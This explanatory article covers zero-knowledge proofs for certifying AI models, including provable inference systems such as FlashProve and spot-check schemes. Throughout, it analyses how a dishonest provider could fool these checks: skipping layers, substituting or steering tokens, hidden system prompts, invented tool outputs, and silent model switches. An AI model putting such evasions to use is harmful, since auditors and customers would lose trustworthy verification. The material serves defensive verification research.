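# Can zero-knowledge proofs certify safety properties of AI models, and what would a verifier need to trust?

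## What a zero-knowledge proof is and how a model is put into one

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret information that makes it true. Cryptographers have studied these proofs since the 1980s, and the compact modern kind first became widely used in private blockchain payments. Researchers now apply them to machine learning, where the secret is usually a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output.

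Zero-knowledge proofs are of interest here because providers may be unwilling or unable to reveal models that others want to check. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, points out that training a large model is expensive and that providers are reluctant to reveal the model. Secrecy can also be a legal duty. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, give the example of a hospital that cannot disclose a clinical model's weights because they may reveal health information about its patients.

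Outsiders want more than the provider's word that the model meets a requirement. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) imagine an auditor who wants to check the accuracy of the model behind an insurer's claim decisions, but the insurer refuses to show the model. Customers of a hosted model also cannot confirm which model answered a prompt, and an outside evaluator cannot confirm that customers get the model it tested, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

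A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider settle some of these questions without revealing the model. It can settle only those that the two sides can state as exact mathematical claims.

### Statement, witness and relation

The prover, usually the model provider, holds the secret model and produces the proof. The verifier, such as a regulator, an auditor or a customer, checks the proof without seeing the model. The statement is the exact public claim that the proof establishes, and the witness is the secret data that makes the claim true, here mainly the weights. The relation R(statement, witness) is a yes-or-no test that equals 1 when the witness makes the statement true. Anyone who had both could run the test, but the verifier has only the statement, so the proof has to convince it that the prover knows a witness for which R equals 1.

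A simple example is a model with two secret weights, (3, −2). The model multiplies each input number by the matching weight and adds the results. The public input is (4, 1), and the provider claims that the output is 10. The claim is true, since 3 × 4 + (−2) × 1 = 10, but the verifier cannot do this calculation because it does not have the weights.

A proof system for this job needs three properties:

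- Completeness: if the witness satisfies R and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts. A provider that really holds (3, −2) can always get the output 10 accepted.
- Soundness: a prover cannot get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. Luck and colleagues note that audits typically need a stronger form, knowledge soundness, under which a prover whose proof passes must actually hold a valid witness. It is not enough that one exists somewhere.
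- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Cryptographers make this precise with a simulator, a procedure that does not have the witness and yet produces conversations that look just like real ones. If such a procedure exists, the real conversations cannot carry information about the weights.

Soundness and zero knowledge are independent properties. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a prover for large language models whose proofs are sound but reveal some values from the computation to the verifier. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and so recommends the system in its current form for models whose weights are already public.

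### Commitments

The claim "the output on (4, 1) is 10" would mean almost nothing if the provider could pick its weights afterwards, because it could find weights that give any output it wanted. The weights (0, 10) and (2, 2), for example, also give 10. The provider therefore first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It computes com = Commit(w; ρ), where w is the weights and ρ is a secret random number. The scheme must be hiding, so that an outsider can learn nothing about w from com, and binding, so that the provider cannot later present different weights that match the same com.

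Without the random number, the weights in a small case like this one would be easy to find. If both are whole numbers from −8 to 7, only 256 pairs exist, and anyone could hash all of them and look for a match with the published hash. Sometimes a plain hash is preferable. Solberg's commitment has no secret randomness, so anyone who downloads an open model can recompute the value and confirm that it belongs to that model.

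The toy relation is now complete. The statement consists of com, the input (4, 1) and the output 10. The witness consists of w = (3, −2) and ρ. R equals 1 when all of these hold:

- Commit(w; ρ) = com
- 4w₁ + w₂ = 10
- w₁ and w₂ are whole numbers from −8 to 7

Knowledge soundness matters here because of the first line. Some commitment schemes hide the weights so well that every possible pair of weights matches com under some choice of ρ. A witness then always exists, whatever the provider did, so the proof is informative only because it shows that the provider knows one. The commitment's binding property ensures that the provider cannot know more than one witness.

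The verifier learns from the proof only that R holds, but the output narrows the weights to four pairs in the permitted range: (1, 6), (2, 2), (3, −2) and (4, −6). The provider would have revealed as much by announcing the number 10 without a proof. If the customer then asks for the output on (1, 0), the answer is 3, and the customer can work out both weights. Zero knowledge limits what the proof reveals beyond the model's answers, but it doesn't stop a customer from collecting answers and drawing inferences from them.

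### From real numbers to whole numbers

Proof systems check equations over a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with every sum and product replaced by its remainder after division by p. Translating a computation into such equations is called encoding it. Neural networks use floating-point numbers, the computer's approximation of decimals, which don't map naturally onto a finite field. The usual solution is to represent each number by an integer and a scale factor, as *ZKTorch* (2025) describes. Rounding the weights to integers in this way is called quantisation.

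Suppose training had produced the weights 0.74 and −0.51. With a scale factor of 4, they become 2.96 and −2.04, which round to 3 and −2. The integer output of 10 then represents 10/4 = 2.5, whereas the original weights give 0.74 × 4 − 0.51 = 2.45. Multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scale factors, so systems such as that of Zhong and colleagues rescale and round again where they need a common scale. Each rounding can add to the difference between the integer model's output and the original's.

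On a standard text set, the integer version that Solberg built picked the same most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) as the 16-bit floating-point model at 86.3% of positions. The integer versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a set of school mathematics problems. So an integer model may be about as capable as the original but still be a different function that often continues a text differently.

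A proof of exact equality needs an exactly defined function, but Solberg notes that floating-point results depend on details such as the order in which a chip adds up numbers, and that one changed token changes every token after it. Solberg concludes that the provider must therefore serve the integer version to its customers. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a preprint by an independent researcher, objects that providers do not serve such versions. When the floating-point answer differs from the integer model's, even an honest provider cannot prove the answer it gave, and the absence of a proof can leak information about the hidden computation. Song would keep the floating-point model and prove that randomly chosen parts of the computation agree with a reference up to rounding error, which is a weaker claim than exact equality but covers the kind of model that providers serve.

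### Keeping the remainders honest

If p = 97 in the toy model, the weight −2 becomes 95, because both numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 97. The sum is then 3 × 4 + 95 × 1 = 107, which leaves remainder 10, matching the original sum 3 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 10.

A provider with the weights (30, −13) could exploit this. Its true output on (4, 1) is 107, which also leaves remainder 10 modulo 97, so the equation alone would let the provider claim that the output is 10. The third condition in the relation prevents this. With weights from −8 to 7, the output on this input lies between −40 and 35, and no two numbers in that interval share a remainder modulo 97. Without the condition, the proof system would still be sound, but it would prove only a claim about remainders, not the intended claim about the output.

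The same problem arises at full scale. Solberg uses a prime p of about 2³¹ because numbers of that size are fast to handle, but a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers, which is common in a language model, can already reach 2²⁹. Every equation in that system therefore comes with bounds that keep both sides below p, and Solberg proves that within those bounds the two sides are equal exactly when their remainders are equal.

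### Layers as equations

A neural network mostly repeats the toy calculation many times. A layer multiplies a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights, and each entry of the result is a weighted sum. The prover could encode every multiplication separately, but that would take too much computation to be practical. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) puts the overhead of general-purpose proof systems at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the work of running the computation, and argues that matrix products need protocols that exploit their structure. By comparison, Help Net Security reports an overhead of about 72 times per GPU for FlashProve, a specialised prototype from the AI company Anthropic.

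Wang uses one such protocol, taken from an earlier system called zkVC, which folds a whole matrix product into a single equation. Suppose the provider runs the toy model on two inputs, (4, 1) and (1, 2), and claims the outputs 10 and −1. The verifier picks a random number z, and the prover shows that

10 + (−1)z = 3(4 + z) + (−2)(1 + 2z).

Both sides come to 10 − z, so the check passes for every z. If the provider had claimed 0 for the second output, the left side would be 10 and the right side 10 − z, which are equal only when z is 0. With 97 possible values of z, the false claim would pass one time in 97. Real systems choose from far larger sets (about 2¹²⁴ values for the corresponding challenges in Solberg's system), which makes the chance negligible. In a real protocol, the commitment hides the weights in this equation, and the prover shows only that the committed values satisfy the equation.

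Multiplying an a × n matrix by an n × b matrix takes a × n × b multiplications, but Wang's encoding needs only on the order of a × n + n × b constraints. If all three dimensions are 1,000, that is roughly two million constraints, compared with a billion multiplications.

Between matrix products, a network applies functions that are not sums and products. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Zhong and colleagues handle such functions with a lookup table, which is a public list of every permitted input and its correct output. The prover shows that its hidden input and output are a pair in the list without revealing which one. If the toy model ended in a ReLU, the table would have 76 rows, from (−40, 0) to (35, 35), and the prover would show that (10, 10) is one of them. The range check on the weights works the same way, using a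 table that lists only the numbers from −8 to 7.

For some functions, checking an answer inside the proof takes less computation than working it out there. Wang's networks, for instance, need square roots. The prover finds the whole-number root r of a value v by any method, and the encoding contains only the test r² ≤ v < (r + 1)². For v = 10, the root is 3, since 9 ≤ 10 < 16.

### From a conversation to a document

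The random z catches a lying prover only if the prover has fixed its claimed outputs before it sees z. An interactive proof guarantees this through the order of messages. The prover commits, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover answers. This works for a single auditor, but a recording of the exchange would not convince anyone else, because the prover and verifier could have agreed on the challenges in advance.

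The Fiat-Shamir step removes the need for the prover and verifier to exchange messages. The prover computes each challenge itself by hashing everything it has committed to so far, and it cannot predict the hash before fixing those values. The proof becomes a single non-interactive message that anyone can check at any time. However, the step is a heuristic with known failures.

Many such systems are zk-SNARKs (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge). "Succinct" means that the proof is much shorter than the computation it covers, and that checking it is much faster than repeating the computation. In Wang's system, the size of the proof does not depend on the depth of the model. "Argument" means that soundness holds against provers with limited computing power, which includes every real prover if the cryptographic assumptions are correct. Some of these systems also need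 a trusted setup, which uses secret randomness to generate public parameters once. Someone must then destroy that randomness, because anyone who keeps it can forge proofs.

### What soundness covers

A valid toy proof shows that the provider holds weights that match com, lie between −8 and 7, and give 10 on the input (4, 1). It does not show whether 10 is a good answer, how the provider got those weights, or whether the provider uses them to answer anyone else.

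Suppose raising the second input number must never raise the output. The weights (3, −2) meet this requirement, but (2, 2) do not. Both give 10 on (4, 1), so a provider with either model can prove that output without violating soundness. To certify the requirement, the provider would have to prove that the committed w₂ is not positive, which takes one more range check in a model with two weights.

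Published systems need the same careful reading. The statement proved in Song's system allows a share of the computation to be wrong and a share of the tokens to break the sampling rule. Both shares are public settings that default to one half. Song acknowledges that, at the default, a provider could substitute just under half of the tokens in every response and its proofs would still pass. Lowering both settings to a tenth raises the number of sampled checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6.

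## Proving which model produced an answer

A proof of inference is a zero-knowledge proof that a given output came from running the committed model on a given input. The statement consists of the commitment com, an architecture f, the input x and the output y. The provider proves that it knows weights W and a random number ρ for which both of these hold:

- Commit(W; ρ) = com
- f(W, x) = y

The architecture is the declared procedure for computing an output from the weights and an input, including the layers, the rounding and the rule for choosing each token. The statement has to include it because a commitment fixes only the values of the weights. For example, the weights (3, −2) give −1 on the input (1, 2) if f is a plain weighted sum, but 0 if f ends in a ReLU.

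A language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Under the simplest rule, the model always picks the token with the highest score. The equation f(W, x) = y then holds exactly when each token of y is the highest-scoring one given x and the earlier tokens of y. The provider already has the whole reply when it starts the proof, so it can check every position in one pass instead of generating the reply again.

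The proved statement does not specify which machine produced the answer, or when. A provider could write the reply with a model that is cheaper to run, run the committed model afterwards, and get a valid proof if the two agree on every token. Song accepts this in FlashProve-Next, on the grounds that computing the matching record afterwards takes at least as much computation as honest inference. The customer loses nothing as long as the tokens must match exactly, because it still gets the reply the committed model would have given.

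A proof of inference also does not hide the customer's prompt from the provider, which reads it in plain text. *NanoZK* (2026) presents a system that proves a model's computation layer by layer and can hide the prompt only from the verifier and outside auditors.

### Linking a certificate to an answer

Suppose a provider proves once that its committed weights pass a test, such as "at most 5% errors on this dataset". This proof is the certificate. With each later answer, the provider includes a proof of inference against the same commitment. By knowledge soundness, the provider must know weights that pass the test and weights that give the answer, and both sets must match the commitment. The two sets must be the same, because otherwise the provider would have broken the commitment's binding property. The answer is therefore the certified model's.

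The argument works only if both proofs use the same architecture and the same rounding. A certificate for an integer version of a model doesn't automatically cover the floating-point original, and this limitation causes most of the problems described below.

*AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that this link attracted considerable attention at a 2026 workshop. It would tell an auditor whether the running model is the one that outsiders evaluated or a modified version that their results no longer cover. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* mentions that regulators could demand proof that a company serves only approved models, without seeing its weights or hardware. Proofs of inference can't establish this by themselves, because a regulator that receives a million valid proofs knows that a million answers match approved models but not how many other answers the company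 gave.

The verifier also needs to get com from someone it trusts. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that a customer who gets the identifier only from the service being checked cannot independently identify the model. The customer could confirm that the same weights produced all the answers it received, but not whose weights they are. A certificate helps if the regulator or auditor publishes it together with com.

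A customer who pays for a large model may also get one that is effectively smaller. Song cites work on "Hollow-LLM", which found that a nominally large architecture can contain zeroed or specially structured weights that make most of the computation unnecessary. For example, a provider could add 998 zeros to the toy model (3, −2) and sell it as a thousand-weight model. A certificate for those thousand weights would still be correct, because the test ran on the weights that the provider uses.

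### FlashProve

Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype of provable inference, as *AViD Workshop 2026* notes, and released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built the system with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only part of the network, about 17 billion weights. The test used a version that a third party had compressed to four bits per weight, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

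FlashProve has an offline step, in which the provider commits to the weights, and a step for each request. In Solberg's summary, an integer function replaces the model, lookup tables handle the non-linear steps, and the cryptography relies on Reed-Solomon codes and Merkle trees.

A Reed-Solomon code treats a row of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and lists the polynomial's values at many points. For the toy weights, the polynomial is 3 − 2t, which equals 1, −1, −3 and −5 at t = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Two different straight lines share at most one point, so changing a weight changes almost every entry, and a verifier can detect the change by checking a few random entries. A Merkle tree is a hierarchy of hashes whose top value commits the provider to the whole list. The provider can then reveal single entries, which the verifier checks against that value.

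Every revealed entry also reveals information about the weights. In the toy case, two entries determine the line. The provider can add a random number r and use 3 − 2t + rt² instead. One entry then reveals nothing, but the entries for t = 1 and t = 2 together reveal 3w₁ + 2w₂, and a third entry reveals both weights. With more random numbers, the provider can reveal more entries before this happens. Song shows that hash-based commitments of this type always eventually stop hiding the weights if the provider keeps revealing entries of the same list in public.

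That is probably why FlashProve's commitment covers only a limited number of requests, roughly 16 million. The provider then has to compute the commitment again, which takes about 39 minutes. One GPU would need almost five years to prove that many full-length requests, but a large service could receive them within days. If the new commitment has a different public value, the old certificate doesn't cover it until the provider proves that both commitments contain the same weights.

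For each request, the provider runs the integer model over the text and proves the computation against the commitment. Help Net Security gives these figures for Maverick:

- The prover handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU with 24 CPU cores. It also needs about 290 GB of ordinary memory, because it loads the weights one layer-sized segment at a time.
- The proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 MB. The client also downloads a 6.5 MB commitment.
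- Verification takes about 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads or 21 seconds on one, and doesn't require a GPU.
- Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model with vLLM, a common serving program, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

Some press accounts, including ENTER.CO's, present the last figure as a multiple of ordinary serving. Ticong specifies the baseline more precisely as prompt processing, in which the server reads a whole text at once. Writing a reply token by token uses a GPU less efficiently, so the multiple for a complete service would probably be lower.

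The main benchmark checked only one generated token per request. Ticong also reports a test that checked every token of the reply and found no measurable difference in speed. This is plausible, since a single pass over the text already computes the scores at every position. The provider's choice of setting matters to the customer because a proof covers only the positions selected for checking, and the rest of the reply could come from any source.

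Infobae lists further limits from Anthropic's technical report. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens and works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides the weights but not the architecture, and the time a proof takes to generate could leak information about the weights. Anthropic did not address that risk in this version. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) points out that the provider generates the proof after the reply, so a customer may act on a tampered answer before the check fails. The repository describes the code as an unmaintained research artefact and includes a slow verifier with machine-checked proofs alongside the fast one for daily use.

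### Proving costs compared

Earlier systems took far longer, even for small models. According to figures collected by Song, ZKML needed 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual CPUs for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights, and zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one GPU for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion. In the 2026 zkComposer paper's measurements, another system, zkGPT, took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens, about 1,560 times as long as the 94.55 milliseconds needed to generate them.

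VerInf is the closest comparison with FlashProve because it proved the same model. VerInf took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Infobae's account of Anthropic's report. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

Two companies report speeds nearer to FlashProve's. Attestable announced its system in August, together with a $20 million seed investment. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results. Attestable's system also uses integers for the matrix products, but it allows about 16,000 tokens, sixteen times as many as FlashProve. Attestable has not published its code, so outsiders can't reproduce the figures. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Lagrange Labs, present the other system in *DeepProve*. They report verification times of 1 to 3.7 seconds, much shorter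 than FlashProve's.

| System | Tokens proved per second | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| VerInf | 0.02 | Llama 4 Maverick; figure from Anthropic's report |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.04 | Model with 0.6 billion weights, consumer GPU, floating point, spot checks (Song) |
| zkGPT | 0.4 | 64 tokens; figure from the zkComposer paper |
| DeepProve | 31 | Proving distributed over several machines (Gailly and colleagues) |
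| Attestable | 53–77 | One H100, a different model from FlashProve's, code unpublished (Infobae) |
| FlashProve | 110 | Llama 4 Maverick, one H100 (Help Net Security) |

The models and machines differ too much for a ranking, but the table shows that proving a very large model now takes seconds per request. The overhead is still too high to prove every request in a commercial service.

### Integer proofs and floating-point replies

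FlashProve also compared the integer model with ordinary floating-point serving, using 192 stored replies from conventional inference. Ticong reports that none of the replies matched the integer model's highest-scoring token at every position, and describes this as a compatibility problem between two ways of running a model. The mismatch isn't evidence that anyone substituted a different model.

The result is less surprising given that each additional token is another chance for a mismatch. If positions were independent, a 100-token reply would match in full only about four times in ten million at the 86.3% agreement per position that Solberg measured. Even at 99% agreement per position, only 37% of such replies would match in full.

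This is the mismatch that Song objects to. Since honest replies fail the check too, a failed proof says little about cheating.

The certificate has the same problem. The toy model in the previous section gave 2.5 in its integer version and 2.45 with its original weights. If an insurer approves claims that score at least 2.48, the integer version would approve this claim and the original would reject it. An error rate measured on one version is therefore an estimate for the other. Serving the integer version, as Solberg recommends, would remove this mismatch.

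### Random sampling and looser matching rules

Most chat services draw each token at random, with probabilities derived from the model's scores, so the same prompt can produce different replies. A fixed seed solves most of this problem. If a known procedure turns the seed into the random numbers, the reply depends only on the scores and the seed, and a proof can cover it. According to Song, FlashProve supports both fixed seeds and always choosing the highest-scoring token.

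The provider could still try many seeds and keep the reply it likes best. FlashProve-Next makes this harder by deriving the random numbers from a secret key inside the commitment, a number the client picks, and a number the provider picks. The client's number also stops the provider from reusing an old reply with its proof. But the provider can keep changing its own number until it gets a reply it likes, and Song explicitly excludes this from the guarantee.

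For replies that don't match exactly, FlashProve has an alternative scoring policy that permits deviations from the highest-scoring token. Ticong notes that acceptance depends on the configured limits and doesn't establish how the text was generated. A proof under this policy shows that the reply is plausible under the committed model, which is much weaker than showing an exact match. A smaller model's replies will often be plausible under a larger one, so a provider could write the reply with a smaller, uncertified model and produce the proof with the larger, certified one. The provider could also steer the text. If two tokens are acceptable at each of 20 positions, regardless of earlier choices, it can pick from about a million replies that all pass.

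Verifiers who hold the weights can also use DiFR, a method listed by the research programme MATS. It compares compact fingerprints of a model's internal activations and tolerates the small differences that arise in normal serving. DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation from two output tokens with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a quantised sample looked more suspicious than an honest one in more than 99.9% of pairs. But the verifier needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed, as Song points out, so an ordinary customer of a closed model can't use it. DiFR is also a statistical test, and good results against known shortcuts don't guarantee that it would catch a provider that designs a new one.

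### Spot checks with FlashProve-Next

A provider can do less work by proving only part of each computation. To choose which part, *NanoZK* ranks layers by Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the output is to changes in a layer, so that an auditor with limited resources can ask for proofs of the most sensitive layers. The ranking agreed well with the measured effect of disturbances (a rank correlation of 0.916). *NanoZK* correctly presents the ranking as an efficiency tool that gives no cryptographic guarantee, because a provider that can predict which layers the auditor will skip can alter those layers.

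Random selection fixes this if the provider can't influence it. Song describes SLP, a system that proves 5 of the 163 blocks of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights. If the provider selected the blocks by hashing its own commitments, it would need 12.5 milliseconds to find commitments whose hash selects none of the blocks it had altered. SLP therefore takes its random numbers from an outside source.

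FlashProve-Next applies spot checks to the floating-point model. The provider commits to the weights as deployed, along with the number formats, hidden prompts, sampling rule and a set of "rounding contracts". A rounding contract is a bound on how far the chip's result for one operation may lie from the exact result. The procedure for a reply is as follows:

1. The serving program runs in floating point as usual, and a recorder stores the inputs and outputs of each matrix product and attention step.
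2. When the reply is complete, the provider commits to this record.
3. A hash of the commitment and the reply selects parts of the computation, with expensive parts more likely to come up, and some of the generated tokens.
4. For each selected part, the proof recalculates the result from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output lies within the permitted distance.

Each check starts from recorded values, so rounding errors don't accumulate from layer to layer. In the toy example, the exact output before quantisation is 2.45. If the permitted distance is 0.01, a recorded output of 2.453 passes, but the quantised weights' output of 2.5 fails. For a certificate, the provider could use the same method to prove each test answer from the floating-point model, but the certificate would then have the same tolerances as the spot checks.

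The number of checks needed depends on how often a cheating provider can retry. If half of the computation is bad, 105 random checks all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that selects its own checks by hashing could make 2⁶⁴ attempts, which raises its chance of passing at least once to about 2⁻⁴¹. Song runs 105 checks on each of three pools (prompt computation, reply computation and tokens), for the total of 315 mentioned earlier. If the client supplies a random seed after the provider has committed, 51 checks per pool are enough to meet a weaker bound, a 2⁻²⁰ chance of cheating successfully in 2³⁰ attempts. Only someone who recorded the commitment before releasing the seed can rely on such a proof.

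Song tested the tolerances on two small models, and all 392,928 honest blocks passed. But a default setting in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, violated the contract. On one model, 2,268 of 3,024 rows in two kinds of matrix product fell outside the permitted distance, by a factor of up to 31. Serving with arithmetic that satisfies the contract reduced speed by 1.2% to 2.7%.

In tests with dishonest providers, replacing the model or quantising it to four bits made all of the computation count as bad under the final version of the accounting. Skipping every second layer was much harder to detect at first. The simulated provider recorded zeros as the inputs of the skipped layers, and because zero times any weight is zero, nearly all of those steps passed the check. The provider saved 38% of the computation, while only 0.011% counted as bad.

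To fix this, Song counts a part as bad if any step that feeds it, up to three levels back, is bad. Under this rule, the results table gives a bad share of 98.7% for this shortcut, but elsewhere the paper gives 38%, in which case the shortcut would still pass at the default threshold of one half.

Some shortcuts remain. Song estimates that a provider could skip about 70% of the prompt computation by zeroing the prompt's intermediate values above an early layer, with a bad share of only about 4%. Song excludes this shortcut because a provider would have to build it specially to fool the checks. That is reasonable if the worry is a company saving money by ordinary means, but less reassuring for a regulator who suspects that a company wants to evade a safety rule.

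For safety, the tolerance on tokens is probably a bigger problem than the tolerance on computation. Even at a threshold of 10%, the strictest for which Song estimates the resources required, a provider could replace 19 tokens in a 200-token reply with no guarantee of detection, and changing one "not" can reverse the meaning of an answer.

FlashProve-Next also works at a much smaller scale than FlashProve. With all 315 checks, Song's first version took 3,878 seconds to prove 152 tokens from a model with 0.6 billion weights, about 1,009 times as long as generating them, and the proof was 150 MB. A newer version with 153 checks took 570 seconds on a larger GPU and reduced the proof to 8 MiB. Song also proved replies from a model with 4 billion weights, but with only six checks, far too few for the bounds above. The advantage of FlashProve-Next is that the provider never needs to renew its weight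 commitment, because the revealed entries stay inside the zero-knowledge proof.

### System prompts, tools and filters

A hosted service usually puts a hidden system prompt s before the customer's message x, so the equation becomes f(W, s followed by x) = y. If the provider can choose s freely and keep it secret, the proof is almost worthless, because the provider could take any text y, write a system prompt that tells the model to repeat y word for word, and prove that the certified weights produced it. The provider therefore has to reveal s, or commit to it before the request arrives.

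FlashProve-Next includes hidden prompts in the model's commitment. When the provider changes a prompt, it issues a new commitment but can reuse the part that covers the weights. The certificate also needs to cover the prompts, because a model that refuses dangerous requests under one system prompt may answer them under another. A certificate for the weights alone therefore doesn't cover the service that customers use.

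Search results and other tool outputs enter the computation in the same way. Song's system commits the provider to the outputs of its own tools before the random checks, but doesn't prove that those outputs are true. A dishonest provider could insert an invented search result to push the committed model towards a chosen answer.

Filters can change an answer without changing the model. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses an intervention that Anthropic applied to its Claude Fable model at serving time. Anthropic revised its approach after public protest. Now, when a classifier flags a question about developing frontier language models, another model, Opus 4.8, answers it, and the customer can see the switch. Forethought concludes that invisible interventions are technically feasible even if the model's training targets stay the same.

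A proof of inference would expose a hidden switch of this kind, because the Opus answer wouldn't match Fable's commitment. It wouldn't show whether the classifier had flagged the question. To show that, the provider could commit to the classifier as a second model and prove its output too, which Song suggests for components outside the main model. Alternatively, the provider could use hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a report on the software it is running. This could cover the whole serving program, but the verifier would have to trust the chip's maker.

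### Answers without a proof

Proving an answer with FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the prompt, so a provider will probably prove only a small share of its answers. Proving 1% of requests would add roughly 70% to 95% to the GPU time the service spends on prompt processing.

Song makes a similar calculation for FlashProve-Next. Proving takes about 103 times as long as generating a single reply, so proving 1% of replies would roughly double the computing bill. This looks too optimistic for a busy service, which would handle requests in batches. In Song's measurements on a smaller GPU, the same model produced 356 tokens per second for one request at a time and 8,468 for 32 requests together. Batching therefore reduces the GPU time per token by a factor of about 24, but it doesn't reduce the time needed for proofs.

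Random audits can still catch large-scale substitution. If customers demand proofs for a random 1% of answers and the provider has used the wrong model for 300 answers, they have a 95% chance of checking at least one of them. If the provider has used the wrong model for only five answers, that chance falls to 5%. This is enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a company routinely serves the certified model, but a patient or an insurance customer who depends on one particular answer needs a proof for that answer.

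The provider also mustn't know in advance which answers customers will choose to audit. FlashProve makes this easy, because a customer who has kept the prompt and the reply can ask for the proof later. A refusal must count as a failed audit, or a dishonest provider would refuse whenever it had used another model. But FlashProve is currently limited to 1,024 tokens, so an honest provider would also have to refuse for any longer conversation.

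## How a claim about a model differs from a claim about a computation

A proof of inference concerns an answer the provider has already given, while a claim that a model is safe also concerns its future answers to inputs nobody has listed yet. Whether a zero-knowledge proof can establish such a safety claim depends on the claim's logical form, especially on which inputs it covers.

### Five forms of claim

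Suppose the toy model (3, −2) recommends doses of a drug. Its inputs are a patient's weight class and degree of kidney damage, and its output is the dose in units, so the patient (4, 1) gets 10. The provider could make five kinds of claim about this model. In the formulas below, W is the secret weights and f(W, x) is the model's output on input x. The formulas for scores, failure rates and training follow Luck and colleagues.

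- One output on one input: f(W, x) = y. The model recommends 10 units for the patient (4, 1).
- A score on a fixed dataset: (number of cases i with f(W, xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n ≤ t, where n is the number of cases, yᵢ is the correct answer to case i and t is the permitted error rate. Suppose doctors prescribed 10, 7, 2 and 6 units to the patients (4, 1), (3, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 0). The model recommends 10, 7, 2 and 9, so its error rate on this dataset is 25%.
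- A failure rate over a distribution: Pr[f(W, x) ≠ y] ≤ t, for cases (x, y) drawn at random from a source D. The model recommends the wrong dose for at most 5% of the patients who will come to the hospital next year.
- A guarantee for every input in a region: f(W, x) ≤ 12 for every x in X. No patient with a weight class from 1 to 4 and kidney damage from 0 to 2 gets more than 12 units.
- A fact about training: W = Train(S, r), where S is the training data and r is the random numbers used in training. Suppose training starts from the weights (4, −1), and S contains one patient, (1, 1), for whom a doctor prescribed 2 units. The model recommends 3, which is 1 too many, so the training procedure subtracts 1 × (1, 1) from the weights and arrives at (3, −2).

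A zero-knowledge proof shows that the provider knows weights that match the commitment and pass a check. The check has to be a finite computation small enough for the provider to carry out. Generating a single output, scoring a model on a dataset and training a model are all finite computations, so the provider can prove them directly if it has enough computing power.

A dataset score is mostly a collection of single outputs, so computing it is arithmetic on a fixed list. For example, *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes a test of whether a model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The provider commits to the model and a reference dataset, and proves the model's prediction for every case. It then sorts the cases into bins by predicted probability and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin. The auditor gets an alert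 if the difference exceeds a public threshold.

*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) defines a proof of training as one that shows the provider trained a model correctly on a committed dataset, without revealing the model or the dataset. This is a claim about how the weights were produced. In the toy case, the proof would show that one training step on the committed record takes the weights from (4, −1) to (3, −2). It would not show that 2 units was the right dose for that patient, or that the finished model gives anyone else the right dose.

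The provider can't prove a failure rate in the same way, because it has no list of next year's patients. It can prove the model's score on a sample, and the verifier can estimate the failure rate from that score. To do so, the verifier has to assume that the sample resembles future cases and that the provider did not fit the model to it. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) study how a verifier can use an untrusted prover's help to check that a model is approximately correct on an unknown distribution. Their verifier has its own access to labelled samples, so it does not depend on the prover for evidence about the distribution.

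The provider can't prove a guarantee over a region by running the model on every patient in it, because the region contains infinitely many patients if the inputs can be fractions. For the toy model, the provider can use algebra instead. The dose is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If w₁ is between 0 and 3 and w₂ is not positive, the first term is at most 3 × 4 = 12 and the second is at most 0, so no patient in the region can get more than 12 units. The provider only has to prove that the committed weights fall in these two ranges, which doesn't require running the model.

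Passing this check is sufficient but not necessary for respecting the limit. The weights (2, 2) also respect the limit, since the largest dose in the region is 2 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 12, but they fail the check on w₂. A model that fails the check may therefore still meet the requirement, in which case the provider needs only a better mathematical argument.

Real networks need much longer arguments. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as a search for a counterexample, an input in the region that violates the requirement. A counterexample needs no further proof, because anyone who has the network can run it on that input and see the violation. To show that no counterexample exists, a verification program produces a mathematical certificate. For networks with ReLUs, this is a tree of cases, with an algebraic contradiction at the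 end of each branch. The tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

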